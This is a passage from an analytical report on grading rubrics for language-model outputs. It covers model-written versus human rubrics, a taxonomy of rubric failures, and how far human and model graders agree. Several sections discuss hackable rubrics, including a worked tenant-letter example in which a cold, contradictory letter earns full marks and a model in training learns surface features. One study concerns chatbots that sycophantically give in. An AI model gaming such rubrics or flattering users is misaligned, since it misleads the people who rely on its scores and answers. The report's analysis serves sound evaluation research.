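Guessing would score 50%, so DeepSeek's 38.8% without a rubric shows how misleading the pairs are. Replacing a judge's own rubric with the human one added between 22 and 28 points for all seven judges. Sampling more rubrics didn't help. Accuracy fell from 48.0% with 4 rubrics to 46.8% with 32 for GPT-4o-mini, and stayed at about 57% for Gemini 3 Flash. The gap between the judges' own rubrics and the human ones is probably smaller on ordinary pairs, since Zhang and colleagues selected these for their difficulty.

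To find out what the models' rubrics lacked, Zhang and colleagues matched the items from five generation methods against the human ones. The methods recovered between 26% and 54% of the human items, and between 54% and 76% of their own items had no human match. They call the second figure a hallucination rate, which is too harsh. A method that writes 15 items for a prompt with 5 human items will almost inevitably leave 10 unmatched, and some of those may be good. The fairest comparison is with the method that wrote about as many items as the humans, 4.4 on average, and 54% of its items had no match.

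They also rated how strict each item was and how necessary it was to the request. Of the models' items, 13.7% were strict but unnecessary, compared with 8.4% of the humans'. In one case, a user asks for Java code that converts every possible SQL query into the form used by MongoDB, another database. The human rubric requires the response to acknowledge that covering all cases is unrealistic. The model's rubric requires particular software libraries that the user never mentioned. A program could check the library requirement more easily, but the libraries don't matter to the request.

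*Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the opposite problem, that models writing their own rubrics fall back on generic qualities such as clarity and completeness, which most responses have. The two accounts are compatible, because a model can write "is clear" next to "uses the JSqlParser library" and still miss what the user needed. Self-written rubrics can also make judging worse on easier material. Across three general benchmarks, the paper's judge averaged 87.0% with no rubric and 78.5% with one it wrote itself.

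To remedy this, they learned the items from people's choices. They took 36,591 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response, and asked a model what distinguished the two. They merged similar answers into a shared bank of roughly a thousand items and trained a small network to pick and weight the relevant ones for a new prompt. Over three rounds, they added items for the pairs that the bank still got wrong or only narrowly right. A judge then received the six most relevant items for each prompt.

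On RubricBench, the bank reached 82.8%, compared with 83.1% for human rubrics and 59.0% for rubrics the same judge wrote itself. GPT-5.4, a newer model, reached only 60.3% with its own rubrics, so a stronger author did little to close the gap. Part of the bank's success may come from familiar material, since its training pairs come from HelpSteer3, one of the datasets behind RubricBench. Sun and colleagues removed training examples that overlapped with the test, but the remaining examples still reflect the shared tastes of the people who labelled both.

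Despite the near-tie, the learned items and the human items often disagreed. Both were right on 69.6% of pairs, but only one was right on 26.8%. Sun and colleagues publish a case won by each side. In the first, a user wanted a self-introduction polished. The human rubric required a revised text rather than an analysis, which led to the right choice, while the learned items rewarded clear bullet points and picked a response that only offered suggestions. In the second, a user wanted a short, polite email. The human items favoured completeness and picked a reply padded with unrequested topics, while the learned items penalised the padding. The second case shows that human authors can also write generic quality items that lead the judge to the wrong answer.

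### Would two experts write the same rubric?

These comparisons treat the human rubrics as the standard, but another expert would probably have written different ones. The benchmarks can't show how different, because they publish only one finished rubric for each prompt. Comparing the lengths of two experts' rubrics wouldn't be enough to measure their disagreement, since two 11-item rubrics might have no items in common.

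The way the projects review their rubrics also hides the variation. In PRBench, the second expert edits the first expert's rubric instead of writing a new one, and people accept many items they wouldn't have thought of themselves. In RubricBench, two annotators each write a rubric from scratch, but the published version contains only the items kept when the two are merged. Missing items can make a judge less accurate. When Zhang and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash two randomly chosen human items per prompt, it picked the preferred response 75.4% of the time, compared with 85.3% when it had up to eight. A judge may therefore perform noticeably worse with the shorter of two experts' rubrics, though a longer list of poor items wouldn't help, as the models' rubrics show.

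None of these studies establishes whether rubric authors differ more over which facts to include or which qualities to reward. Qualities seem more a matter of taste, but "is clear" and "is courteous" are also the first items most people would think of, so two authors may well both include them. Facts are less predictable. One author of the tenant rubric might require the letter to mention the notice period, another the lease clause that allows the increase, and a third neither, although all three would agree on whether a given letter mentions them. Whether an item belongs in the rubric is therefore a matter of judgment, even when the item is checkable, such as a date or a sum of money.

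RubricBench's matching method could settle the question. Researchers would match the items in two experts' rubrics for the same prompt, label the unmatched items as facts or qualities, and compare each kind's share of the unmatched items with its share of all items. They would need to label carefully, because models often disagreed when they sorted HealthBench's criteria.

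## Can clarity and tone be rewritten as observable behaviours?

Rewording "has a courteous tone" as "thanks the tenant" is one way to make a judgment item easier to grade. An author can combine five techniques, of which the early ones narrow the grader's judgment and the later ones increasingly replace it.

A rubric writer can start by naming the reader and the purpose. If an item says only "is clear", each grader has to imagine a reader, and one may picture a lawyer while another pictures a student renting a first room. A better item is "a tenant who has never read a lease could say, after one reading, what she will pay and from when". Graders still have to judge whether she could, but they all have the same reader and purpose in mind.

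The next step is to replace the adjective with behaviours, the things a clear letter does. For example, it might tell the tenant what she has to do, which a grader can find in the text. *Xpertbench* requires something like this, since every item has to specify concrete content, format or reasoning.

Each behaviour then needs its own item. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents, as an example of a good rubric, one for an email declining a meeting. It awards 2 points to an email that "includes a decline + proposes an alternative time", but this item combines two behaviours. Splitting it also exposes a second problem, because the prompt never asked for another time.

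Some behaviours come in degrees, so the rubric author adds a threshold or examples. Without a threshold, even length can be a judgment item. In *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a model judge classified the response length in 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. It recognised 70% of the responses that were too brief but only 14% of those that were too wordy. A word limit would have made these verdicts a matter of counting. Where counting doesn't work, the author can add *anchors*, which are short examples of what passes and what fails.

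The last technique is to list the faults that a quality rules out. Courteous letters can take many forms, but a rubric author can list several things they don't contain, such as statements blaming the tenant.

### Both items, rewritten

In the original rubric for the tenant letter, "is clear to a lay reader" and "has a courteous tone" were worth 4 points each. An author who applied all five techniques might replace them with eight items worth 1 point each.

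| Old item | New item | What settles the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | States the new rent in the first two sentences | Code |
| Clear | Tells the tenant what she has to do, or that she need do nothing | Reading |
| Clear | Has no sentence longer than 25 words | Code |
| Clear | Uses no unexplained term that someone who has never read a lease wouldn't know ("indexation" fails, "deposit" passes) | Reading, with some judgment |
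| Courteous | Greets the tenant | Code, for common greetings |
| Courteous | Ends with a polite closing, such as "Kind regards" | Code, for common closings |
| Courteous | Tells the tenant how to ask questions | Reading |
| Courteous | Does not criticise the tenant ("since you never reply" fails) | Reading, with some judgment |

With the new items, a program can award about 24 of the 32 points, rather than 20. Only two of the eight items still need much judgment, and both have examples. However, three of the new items give a letter points for not containing something, so a blank page now earns 5 points, up from 2 on the original rubric.

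A blank page is easy to exclude. The following letter is harder to deal with:

> Dear tenant,
>
> The rent will be 1,236 euros. That is 3% more. The change starts on 1 March. Payments you have already arranged stay at the old amount. Please check your monthly payment. Maintenance costs have gone up. You can write to my office with questions. The amount is final and I do not expect to hear from you.
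>
> Kind regards

The letter scores 32 out of 32 because it has the right figures, a reason, short sentences, ordinary words, a greeting and a polite closing. But a tenant who pays by automatic transfer can't tell whether she owes 1,200 or 1,236 euros in March, and the last sentence is so cold that it undermines the offer to answer questions. Most readers would fail the letter on both of the original judgment items, so it would score 24.

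The new items can also lower a good letter's score. Suppose another landlord thanks the tenant for looking after the flat before mentioning the rent, uses one 27-word sentence, and doesn't say what the tenant has to do because she obviously has to pay. That letter may be warm and clear, but it loses 3 points and scores 29. If these two letters were the only ones in a training group, GRPO would give the cold one +1 and the warm one −1.

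The author could add "does not contradict itself about the amount" and "does not discourage questions", and the cold letter would then lose points. But an author writes items like these after seeing a bad letter, and a model in training keeps producing new bad letters. The item about what a tenant could say after one reading already catches the contradiction, because it relies on a reader's judgment. Keeping that item alongside the new ones would probably be better than replacing it.

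### A taxonomy of rubric failures

Aich and colleagues, most of whom work at the data company Snorkel AI, developed the *RubrIc Failure Taxonomy* (RIFT), which lists nine ways a rubric can fail, including what went wrong here. Three experts critiqued real rubrics, and a model proposed categories based on the critiques. The experts then revised the categories over four rounds and 85 rubrics, until they found no new types of failure in new rubrics.

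| Group | Failure mode | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Subjective language | Evaluative words have no objective anchor |
| Reliability | Ungrounded verification | A checkable fact has no reference, source or procedure |
| Reliability | Non-atomic | One item bundles several requirements |
| Validity | Missing criteria | No item covers something the prompt requires |
| Validity | Rigid | An item is stricter or narrower than the prompt |
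| Validity | Redundant | Several items reward the same behaviour |
| Validity | Hackability | Surface features are enough for a top score |
| Validity | Misaligned | An item grades the wrong objective or assumes something false |
| Validity | Miscalibrated weighting | Minor items can make up for failing a core one |

*Reliability* here means that different graders would reach the same verdicts, and *validity* means that the items measure what they are supposed to measure.

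An item has *subjective language* if it depends on a word like "clear" or "professional" and offers no checklist, threshold, example or decision rule. Any meaningful anchor is enough to avoid the label, even if the word remains somewhat subjective. "Is courteous, for example by thanking the tenant" would therefore pass, although graders could still disagree about whether many letters meet it.

*Ungrounded verification* applies when an answer exists but the rubric doesn't help the grader find it. For example, an item might require that "totals are correct" for a set of 30 invoices but not list the totals. The term also covers open-ended demands such as "all facts are true", where the rubric doesn't specify which facts to check or which sources to trust. A *non-atomic* item combines requirements without a rule for partial credit, as in 10 points for a summary that is "clear, accurate, comprehensive,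 concise, and engaging".

The rewritten letter rubric has fewer reliability failures than the original but more validity failures. The 25-word sentence limit is rigid because the landlord never asked for it. Checking for a greeting and a closing makes the rubric hackable, as the cold letter shows.

### Damaging good rubrics on purpose

To test whether each failure leaves a recognisable trace, Aich and colleagues took 60 rubrics written by human experts, half for professional work and half for command-line tasks. They damaged the rubrics in eight ways, leaving out miscalibrated weighting, which changes the points and not the wording. Damaging half the items in every rubric gave 480 variants. Damaging a quarter and then three-quarters of the items in 15 rubrics gave another 240, for 720 in total. A model rewrote the items, for example by replacing an item's quantities and conditions with vague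 praise.

They then computed 17 measurements of each rubric. For one of these, five simulated experts vote on whether each item is essential. If n of N experts say yes, the item scores

(n − N/2) / (N/2)

so four votes out of five give (4 − 2.5) / 2.5, or 0.6. This score fell furthest when the damage replaced an item's real requirement with a keyword, a heading or a count. That was the largest effect in the whole test, and it is a warning for anyone rewriting "is courteous" as "ends with 'Kind regards'". The votes came from a model playing experts, however, and real ones might be more forgiving.

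On the 480 half-damaged variants, a simple statistical classifier used the changes in the 17 measurements between the clean and damaged rubrics to identify the type of damage. It was correct 75.0% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Claude Opus 4.8, which read the rubrics and named the failure directly, scored 56.7%.

The comparison favours the classifier, which had the clean version of each rubric to compare with, while the judge saw only one version at a time. The judge also had to recognise the 60 undamaged rubrics among the 540 it read, and did so only 18% of the time. Its accuracy on the damaged rubrics alone was about 61%. Rubric authors normally have no clean version, so the classifier's 75.0% doesn't show how well the method would diagnose a new rubric.

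The classifier often confused subjective language with ungrounded verification, and misaligned items with rigid ones. Treating each pair as a single mode raises its accuracy to 89.4%. The judge identified none of the 60 rubrics with ungrounded verification. Subjective language and ungrounded verification look similar because both keep an item's topic and remove the specifics, but they need different repairs. "The totals are correct" needs a list of totals, whereas "is courteous" needs anchors or a grader whose judgment the rubric's author trusts.

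Average item relevance would also be a misleading target for improving a rubric. It went up when the damage merged two items into one, because a merged item relates to more of the task.

### How common are these failures in medical rubrics?

*Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) used models to apply an earlier version of the taxonomy, with eight failure modes, to three medical benchmarks. The table gives the share of items with each failure, except in the last row, which gives the share of conversations. Physicians wrote the 1,135 items in HealthBench Professional, and experts wrote the 5,262 in MentalHealthBench.

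| Failure mode | HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.4 alone | HealthBench Professional, majority of five judges | MentalHealthBench, GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned or rigid | 65.4% | 55.9% | 43.9% |
| Subjective | 40.7% | 16.4% | 10.9% |
| Non-atomic | 29.6% | 11.3% | 3.6% |
| Ungrounded | 23.3% | 20.6% | 11.5% |
| Missing criteria | 97.7% | 89.1% | 64.0% |

The other three modes concern whole rubrics. On HealthBench Professional, the five judges' estimates for "low signal" rubrics, which don't separate good responses from bad ones, ranged from 12.4% to 89.7%, and their estimates for hackable rubrics ranged from 1.6% to 41.9%. GLM-5.3 Flash's estimates for MentalHealthBench were 28.7% for low signal, 8.2% for hackable and 8.8% for redundant.

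These rates depend so much on the judge that they are of limited use. Average kappa between pairs of judges ranged from 0.08 to 0.30 across the modes, although the same models reached 0.74 to 0.88 when they marked whether responses met the items. The high rate for "misaligned or rigid" may also reflect good medicine, because a physician can reasonably require a warning that the patient didn't ask for.

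Dixit and Hosseini tested one repair: they split bundled items and had the same judge mark the same responses again. Suppose the tenant rubric gave 6 points for at least one of three gestures: thanking the tenant, apologising for the rise, or offering to answer questions. Splitting this into three 2-point items would lower the score of a letter with one gesture from 6 to 2. If the original item had required all three gestures, the split would raise the score of a letter with two from 0 to 4.

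In conversations with "at least one" items, splitting them lowered HealthBench Professional scores by 8.2 to 15.9 percentage points, depending on which models answered and graded. Splitting "all of" items raised scores by 18.9 points in the conversations that had them. Across the whole benchmark, the effects were much smaller and left the ranking of six models unchanged. On MentalHealthBench, splitting raised scores slightly, because over half of its "at least one" items are penalties.

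Dixit and Hosseini acknowledge that neither version is necessarily correct, since a physician who wrote "at least one" may have meant it. Similarly, one courteous gesture may be all that a letter needs, and courtesy doesn't increase in proportion to the number of gestures.

### Does rewording make graders agree?

Judges tend to agree more on concrete items. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026), which compares two ways for a model to use a collection of research papers, had two model judges mark 26 answers on four criteria. They agreed most on the most concretely worded criterion and least on the most general one. But the criteria also cover different things, and the paper notes that showing the wording to be the cause would require testing the same criterion written at several levels of detail.

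Studies with human raters often report good agreement after a rewrite, but they change other things at the same time. In *MindTailor* (2026), five people rated a system that offers emotional support, and their agreement was low. The researchers then added more concrete descriptions and examples for each point on the scale and had people rate again. This time the *intraclass correlation* was 0.645, meaning that an estimated 64.5% of the variation in the five raters' average scores came from real differences between the responses.

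The second round covered only the 40% of samples with the most disagreement and mostly involved the raters whose scores were furthest from the middle, so agreement would probably have risen even with the old wording. The agreement figure is also for the average of five raters, and the standard formula gives about 0.27 for a single rater.

*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) shows another way to get annotators to agree. They judged whether a chatbot that changed its position did so on principle or gave in. After a pilot with low agreement on this question, the researchers required a direct quotation as evidence of principle, told annotators to choose "gave in" when in doubt, and added a category for borderline cases. Kappa was then 0.74 for one chatbot and 0.72 for another, above the target of 0.7.

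A default answer makes annotators agree on doubtful cases, but the cases remain just as doubtful. It also reduces the number of changes of position that count as principled. The paper calls its rate of principled changes an upper bound, but it seems to be a lower bound, because the quotation rule and the default can only reduce it.

With model judges, researchers can test the wording more directly by changing the rubric and keeping the human scores fixed. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) did this for school essays in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*. They gave the judge extra context and three sample essays (strong, middling and weak), and measured its agreement with the human scores using *Kendall's tau*, which is 1 when two graders rank the essays identically and 0 when their rankings are unrelated.

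On one essay question, the edits raised GPT-4o's agreement on all five qualities, with tau rising from 0.452 to 0.554 for word choice and from 0.497 to 0.544 for organisation. The same edits lowered Llama 3.1 70B's agreement on three of the five, including word choice, where tau fell from 0.547 to 0.507. Both models are old now, but the contrast is a reason to test a rewritten item on the judge that will use it. Sharma and colleagues found a smaller benefit from putting short examples inside items, which improved agreement between people and model judges by 3 to 4% on yes-or-no verdicts.

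*Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) is the most careful test of whether rewriting the criteria that judges disagree about makes them agree more with each other and with people. Five judges from three companies first marked a sample of responses on 75 small criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote the most disputed criteria, using the judges' explanations and, where possible, examples that all the judges had passed or failed. As a control, it rewrote an equal number of other criteria in the same way.

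The table shows how agreement changed compared with the original rubrics. *Krippendorff's alpha* measures agreement among the judges. It works like kappa but allows for several graders and ordered scales. Each dataset uses a different measure of agreement with people, so only the direction of change is comparable across rows.

| Dataset | Change among the judges | Change with people |
|---|---|---|
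| News summaries | +0.069 | −0.007 |
| HealthBench | −0.012 | −0.023 |
| Chat replies | +0.027 | +0.005 |

Only the rise for news summaries met the standard that Han and Kim had set in advance. Rewriting the control criteria for those summaries produced almost no gain, so choosing the disputed criteria mattered. But the judges came no closer to the experts, and no change in agreement with people was statistically reliable after correction for the number of tests.

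The likely explanation is that a vague criterion has several readings, and a rewrite keeps only one of them. The judges then converge on the editor's reading, which may not be the one the experts had in mind. This risk is smaller when the person who wrote the item also rewrites it.

Splitting the rubrics into lists of criteria, without rewording them, slightly lowered agreement among the judges on two of the datasets. The editor could also assign criteria to code, but it assigned none of the 75. It had only four programs to choose from, for faults like repeated phrases and cut-off endings, so this doesn't show that code couldn't check the criteria.

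### The validity objection

Medical schools had a similar debate long before language models, after decades in which examiners had been replacing subjective assessments of clinical competence with more objective ones. In *Pitfalls in the pursuit of objectivity*, van der Vleuten, Norman and de Graaff (1991) distinguish two ideas that had been conflated in this change: *objectivity*, the goal of measurement free of subjective influence, and *objectification*, a set of strategies for reducing measurement error. They reviewed studies comparing the two kinds of test and concluded that objectified tests are not inherently more reliable. They also warned that such tests may measure trivial content and harm how students study.

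Both warnings apply to the rewritten tenant rubric. Greetings and closings are trivial compared with courtesy, and a model in training, like a student who sits the same exam thousands of times, will learn to include them whether or not it learns to be courteous.

A defender of rewriting can reply that a score has to be reliable before it can be valid, a principle that Aich and colleagues take from measurement theory. If graders can't agree on whether a letter is courteous, the points for courtesy are partly noise. This is a fair point, but it is compatible with van der Vleuten and colleagues' claim that objectifying a test doesn't guarantee reliability. The results for HealthBench and chat replies suggest that rewording doesn't guarantee it either.

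A stronger reply is that the 1991 evidence comes from exams in clinical skill and may not apply to checks run by code. A program that counts the words in each sentence gives the same verdict every time, so that item is reliable. But sentence length is only weak evidence of whether a tenant will understand the letter, and this part of the objection worries rubric authors most.

The companion paper, also titled *Pitfalls in the pursuit of objectivity*, proposes as a compromise that examiners choose a method to suit the purpose of each test, weighing what they gain against what they lose. A landlord who mainly needs the right amount and date in every letter can freely rewrite judgment items as checkable ones and lose little. A company training a model to write to people in difficulty has more to lose, because tone may be much of what it wants the model to learn.

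Some assessments may lose their purpose if their criteria are rewritten as observable behaviours. Driessen, van der Vleuten and colleagues, in *The use of qualitative research criteria for portfolio assessment*, studied student portfolios, which are meant to be personal. They expected stricter criteria to make raters agree more but to reduce the flexibility and authenticity that portfolios exist for, so they evaluated the assessment by the standards of qualitative research instead of by its reliability. A rubric author with the same concern about courtesy can leave the item as a judgment. The author could perhaps ask the judge which of two letters is more courteous, since Kim, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Tutor*, consider models more discerning and closer to human judgment when they compare responses than when they score them one at a time.

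## On which items do human graders disagree?

HealthBench offers evidence on the common belief that graders agree on facts and disagree on style, because physicians marked models' responses as well as writing rubrics for them. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of these verdicts, which 186 physicians gave on 29,511 cases. A case is one response to one conversation, marked on one of 34 consensus items. In 94.1% of the cases, two physicians gave verdicts, and in the rest, three to five did. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases, and 77.0% of all the verdicts were "met".

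At a 77% pass rate, physicians would agree on 64.6% of cases by chance (0.77 × 0.77 + 0.23 × 0.23). The observed agreement of 77.5% therefore gives a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.36, or (0.775 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646). This is approximate because the calculation assumes that every case had two graders and that all physicians were equally lenient.

### Graders, items and cases

To find out where the variation comes from, Borgohain and Mariathas counted "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0, then modelled each verdict as the sum of an overall average, an adjustment for the physician, an adjustment for the item, and a remainder. The variance of the verdicts divides as follows.

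| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Item | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Remainder | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The square root of each variance gives the typical size of the effect. A physician one standard deviation more lenient than average passes about 7 more responses in every 100, while an item one standard deviation easier than average gets about 17 more passes. Differences in how strict graders are therefore explain only a small part of the disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the verdicts of seven outlying physicians, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points. They also compared 26 medical specialties and found no two that differed reliably in how often physicians disagreed.

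The 81.8% of variation includes differences between responses as well as disagreement between physicians, because Borgohain and Mariathas's model has no term for the case. If two physicians both pass one response and both fail another on the same item, they agree completely, but the difference between the two responses still counts toward the 81.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas largely treat the whole figure as disagreement.

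The approximate kappa can help separate real differences between responses from disagreement over particular cases. When graders are about equally lenient, kappa is close to the share of the variation that both graders have in common, here 36.5% before rounding. Differences between items account for 15.8 points of that, so real differences between responses account for about 21. Subtracting those 21 points from the variation not due to graders or items leaves about 61% as disagreement over particular cases. Even if this rough estimate is off by a third, that share is still much larger than the part due to graders or items.

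Some of that 61% may come from physicians who would contradict themselves if they marked the same case twice. None did, so the data can't show how often this would happen. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists diagnosed the same breast biopsies at two different times and repeated their own diagnosis of atypia (abnormal cells) only 53% of the time. They suggest that such inconsistency could make up 20% to 40% of the remainder.

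They also directly modelled whether the graders split on each case. The item explained between 3.6% and 3.9% of the variation on three measures, and 6.9% in a model for yes-or-no outcomes. Knowing the item therefore helps predict whether a response will pass, but is much less useful for predicting whether graders will split on it.

Items can differ enough to matter to a rubric author even though they explain a small percentage of the variance. With a disagreement rate of 22.5%, the total variance is 0.225 × 0.775, or 0.174. Items account for 3.9% of that, or 0.0068, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.08. Disagreement rates for items therefore typically fall within about 8 percentage points of the average, or between roughly 14% and 31%, and graders disagree about twice as often on an item at the top of that range as on one at the bottom. The item explains little of the variance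 because, even at 31%, graders agree on most responses.

### What makes physicians split?

Borgohain and Mariathas came closest to testing the common belief with an analysis of items' wording. They used the three models' labels to calculate the share of each item's criteria that were normative, and physicians disagreed more often on items with a larger share. An increase of one standard deviation in that share multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 1.22, enough to raise a rate of 22.5% to about 26%. Item length and response length had no reliable effect. Together, the three measures explained 1.2% of the variation in disagreement.

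This is weak support for the belief, but the test was limited. There were only 34 items to compare, most of their criteria were normative, and the labels were uncertain. None of these general items can require a particular figure or date.

Missing information had a larger effect. In a separate exercise, physicians had agreed on labels for the kind of uncertainty in some of the conversations. Borgohain and Mariathas matched these labels to 8,526 cases.

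| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians split |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only real medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% |

The odds of a split are 0.39 (0.28/0.72) in the last row and 0.15 in the first, a ratio of about 2.55. Real medical uncertainty had no detectable effect, with a ratio of 1.01. In a separate set of labels, physicians also split more often when the conversation lacked enough context (35.3% of cases) than when it had enough (25.8%).

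Physicians disagree no more when medicine has no settled answer than when it has one, probably because they are judging the response rather than the medical question. Two physicians who know that the evidence conflicts can easily agree that a response should mention the conflict. It is less clear what a good response looks like when a patient asks whether a painkiller is safe "with my tablets" without naming them. One physician may pass a general warning, while another may fail any response that doesn't ask which tablets the patient means.

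The comparison groups cases by type of conversation without holding the item constant, so part of the gap may come from differences between the items that physicians marked in each group. The type of uncertainty explains only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, and physicians still disagreed on about one case in eight when the conversation had no uncertainty.

Physicians also split more on borderline responses. Borgohain and Mariathas measured quality by the share of verdicts that were "met". Physicians split on 1.9% of cases when that share was above 94% and on 38.5% when it was below half. The fitted curve peaks at middling quality and falls again for clearly bad responses. The pattern is partly automatic, because the same verdicts determine both quality and disagreement, and physicians can't split often on responses that nearly all of them pass. After Borgohain and Mariathas excluded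 each case's own verdicts from its quality score, quality still explained 3.0% of the variation. The evidence for agreement is weaker for bad responses than for good ones, since the lowest group combines everything with a pass rate below half.

Disagreements between graders were hard to predict from the text of a case. A model using five simple features, including the lengths of the item and the response, ranked a disputed case above an undisputed one 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models that used *embeddings*, which are numerical summaries of a text's meaning, did no better than guessing.

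### Items that name a specific fact

People agree much more often when an item names a particular piece of knowledge. *BLUEX v2* (Santos, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from the written entrance exams of two Brazilian universities. A language model broke each official answer into yes-or-no items, and two human reviewers independently marked five models' answers to 11 questions. The reviewers agreed on 94.5% of 200 verdicts, with a kappa of 0.820.

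Those two figures imply that chance agreement was 69% and that, if both reviewers were equally lenient, they passed about 81% of the items. That is close to the 77% in HealthBench, so the pass rate can't explain why the reviewers disagreed on 5.5% of verdicts and the physicians on 22.5%. However, the Brazilian sample is small, and the reviewers disagreed on only 11 verdicts.

*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for systems that search the web and write research reports. Each item comes from a link between two Wikipedia pages and tests whether the report covers the relationship between their subjects. For example, one item for a report on the history of dungeon-exploration games concerns the use of predefined seeds to generate large worlds. Ten PhD-level annotators labelled 3,695 pairs of a report and an item as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. Two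 of them labelled each pair independently, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.841.

The 3,695 pairs came from only 12 reports, or about 308 items per report. A list that long probably includes many points the report never mentions, and graders can easily agree that those are missing. Kappa corrects for how often graders pass items, but not for how many of the cases are easy.

The table sets these figures beside the approximate kappa for HealthBench and two results from earlier in the report.

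| Study | What the items ask about | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Borgohain and Mariathas | General standards for medical responses | About 0.36 |
| Akyürek and colleagues | Specific points of law and finance | 0.589 |
| Santos and colleagues | Points from an official exam answer | 0.820 |
| Huang and colleagues | Relationships between two named subjects | 0.841 |
| Wang and colleagues | Mostly results and extracted facts | 0.912 |

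Graders tend to agree more when an item specifies more of what they should find. The studies also differ in subject, grader training and response quality, so specific wording may not be the only cause. The 0.589 for Akyürek and colleagues shows that specific wording isn't enough for high agreement.

The HealthBench figure slightly overstates how well physicians agree, because it pools all 34 items and some of the agreement comes from physicians marking easy items as met and hard ones as not met. With the differences between items removed, about 21 of the remaining 84 points of variation are common to both graders, so kappa within a typical item would be closer to 0.25.

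### Do graders agree less about style?

The studies above show that people can agree about facts, but testing whether they disagree about style requires items about style. Rao and Callison-Burch reported agreement on each item for CHARM-100, their set of 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. A second annotation pass, done without access to the original labels, covered 50 of the conversations.

| Item | Possible answers | Kappa |
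|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | Four steps | 0.870 |
| Satisfaction | Four steps | 0.781 |
| Helpfulness | Four steps | 0.777 |
| Factual accuracy | Met or not met | 0.622 |
| Specificity | Four steps | 0.565 |
| Response length | Too brief, too wordy or just right | 0.506 |

Agreement was much higher on whether a response sounds natural than on whether it was accurate. This seems to reverse the common belief, but the kappas aren't comparable. For the items with four steps, Rao and Callison-Burch used *quadratic weighting*, which penalises a disagreement by the square of the distance between the two ratings, so near misses lower the kappa only slightly.

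Suppose two graders rate 16 letters for naturalness on a four-step scale, and each grader uses every step four times. They give 8 letters the same rating and differ by one step on the other 8. Ordinary kappa is (0.50 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or 0.33. With quadratic weighting, the average squared distance is 0.5, compared with 2.5 for graders who rate at random, so kappa is 1 − 0.5/2.5, or 0.80. The same ratings can therefore look poor or excellent depending on which kappa is used.

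Only the factual accuracy and response length items have unweighted kappas, 0.622 and 0.506 respectively. Fifty conversations are too few to conclude much from the difference.

More seriously, these figures may not describe human graders at all. A language model wrote the conversations, and the original labels came from the same synthetic process. Rao and Callison-Burch don't say that a person made the second set of labels, and they describe the exercise as an audit of label stability rather than an estimate of agreement between people. A conversation written to sound robotic may also be easier to label than a real one.

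*Exposía* (Zyska, Rozovskaya and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a direct comparison, because instructors graded both form and content in the same 55 draft research proposals by computer science students. Two instructors independently graded each draft on 36 items, most of which were worth up to one or two points. The instructors had trained together or watched a recorded training session. The table shows six of the nine groups of items.

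| Group | Items | Weighted agreement | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form and structure | 2 | 0.97 | 0.33 |
| Schedule | 4 | 0.93 | 0.36 |
| Language and quality | 2 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Approach | 8 | 0.77 | 0.22 |
| Motivation | 7 | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| Methodology | 7 | 0.62 | 0.18 |

The instructors agreed most about form and least about content as measured by weighted agreement, which gives partial credit for close scores and doesn't correct for chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which does correct for chance, is low in every category and lower for language than for methodology.

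Zyska and colleagues prefer weighted agreement because more than 90% of the scores were identical on several items, and alpha can mislead in such cases. Their concern is reasonable, but agreement that isn't corrected for chance makes graders look too consistent on those same items, as it did for the tone of the ten letters. So neither column is enough to tell whether form or content is harder to grade.

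Content items can cover facts, such as a tenant's new rent, or matters of expert opinion, such as whether a methodology suits a research question. The instructors had some of their lowest agreement on content items that call for judgment, which is compatible with high agreement on facts.

The evidence supports the belief that graders agree on factual items only when those items are specific. There is less evidence that graders disagree more about style than about facts, since neither CHARM-100 nor the proposals show this when the measures are comparable.

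### How can a factual item split graders?

Disagreement on an item probably depends more on the share of responses that are borderline than on whether the item concerns a fact. Suppose graders always agree on clear cases and toss a coin on borderline ones. Two coin tosses differ half the time, so the 22.5% disagreement rate in HealthBench would mean that 45% of cases were borderline, and the 5.5% rate for the Brazilian exams would mean 11%. Real graders don't decide borderline cases at random, but the calculation shows how an item can get high agreement because few responses are borderline. Items about a specific fact usually have few borderline responses, but a response can be borderline if it gives only part of the fact, implies it, or leaves out something related.

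Graders may disagree about items that a report only partly satisfies. On a yes-or-no item, two graders may notice the same gap, yet one marks the item satisfied and the other doesn't. Huang and colleagues let annotators mark an item "partially satisfied" when a report covered a substantive part of the requirement but missed an essential detail. The annotators still had to decide which details were essential.

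Zyska and colleagues describe an item that awards up to 2 points for a clear research question. One student's draft described the general goals of a project on cancer treatment but didn't state a question. One instructor gave it 1 point and the other gave it 0. Both noticed that the question was missing, and they disagreed only about whether a recognisable direction deserved some credit.

*Implied answers.* One example exam question from Santos and colleagues asks about the role of ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, in muscle contraction. One rubric item requires the answer to mention that the links between two muscle proteins separate. Suppose an answer says only that a muscle without ATP stays locked. A grader who knows physiology can infer the missing step, because the muscle stays locked when those links can't separate, and may pass the answer. Another grader may require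 the answer to state it.

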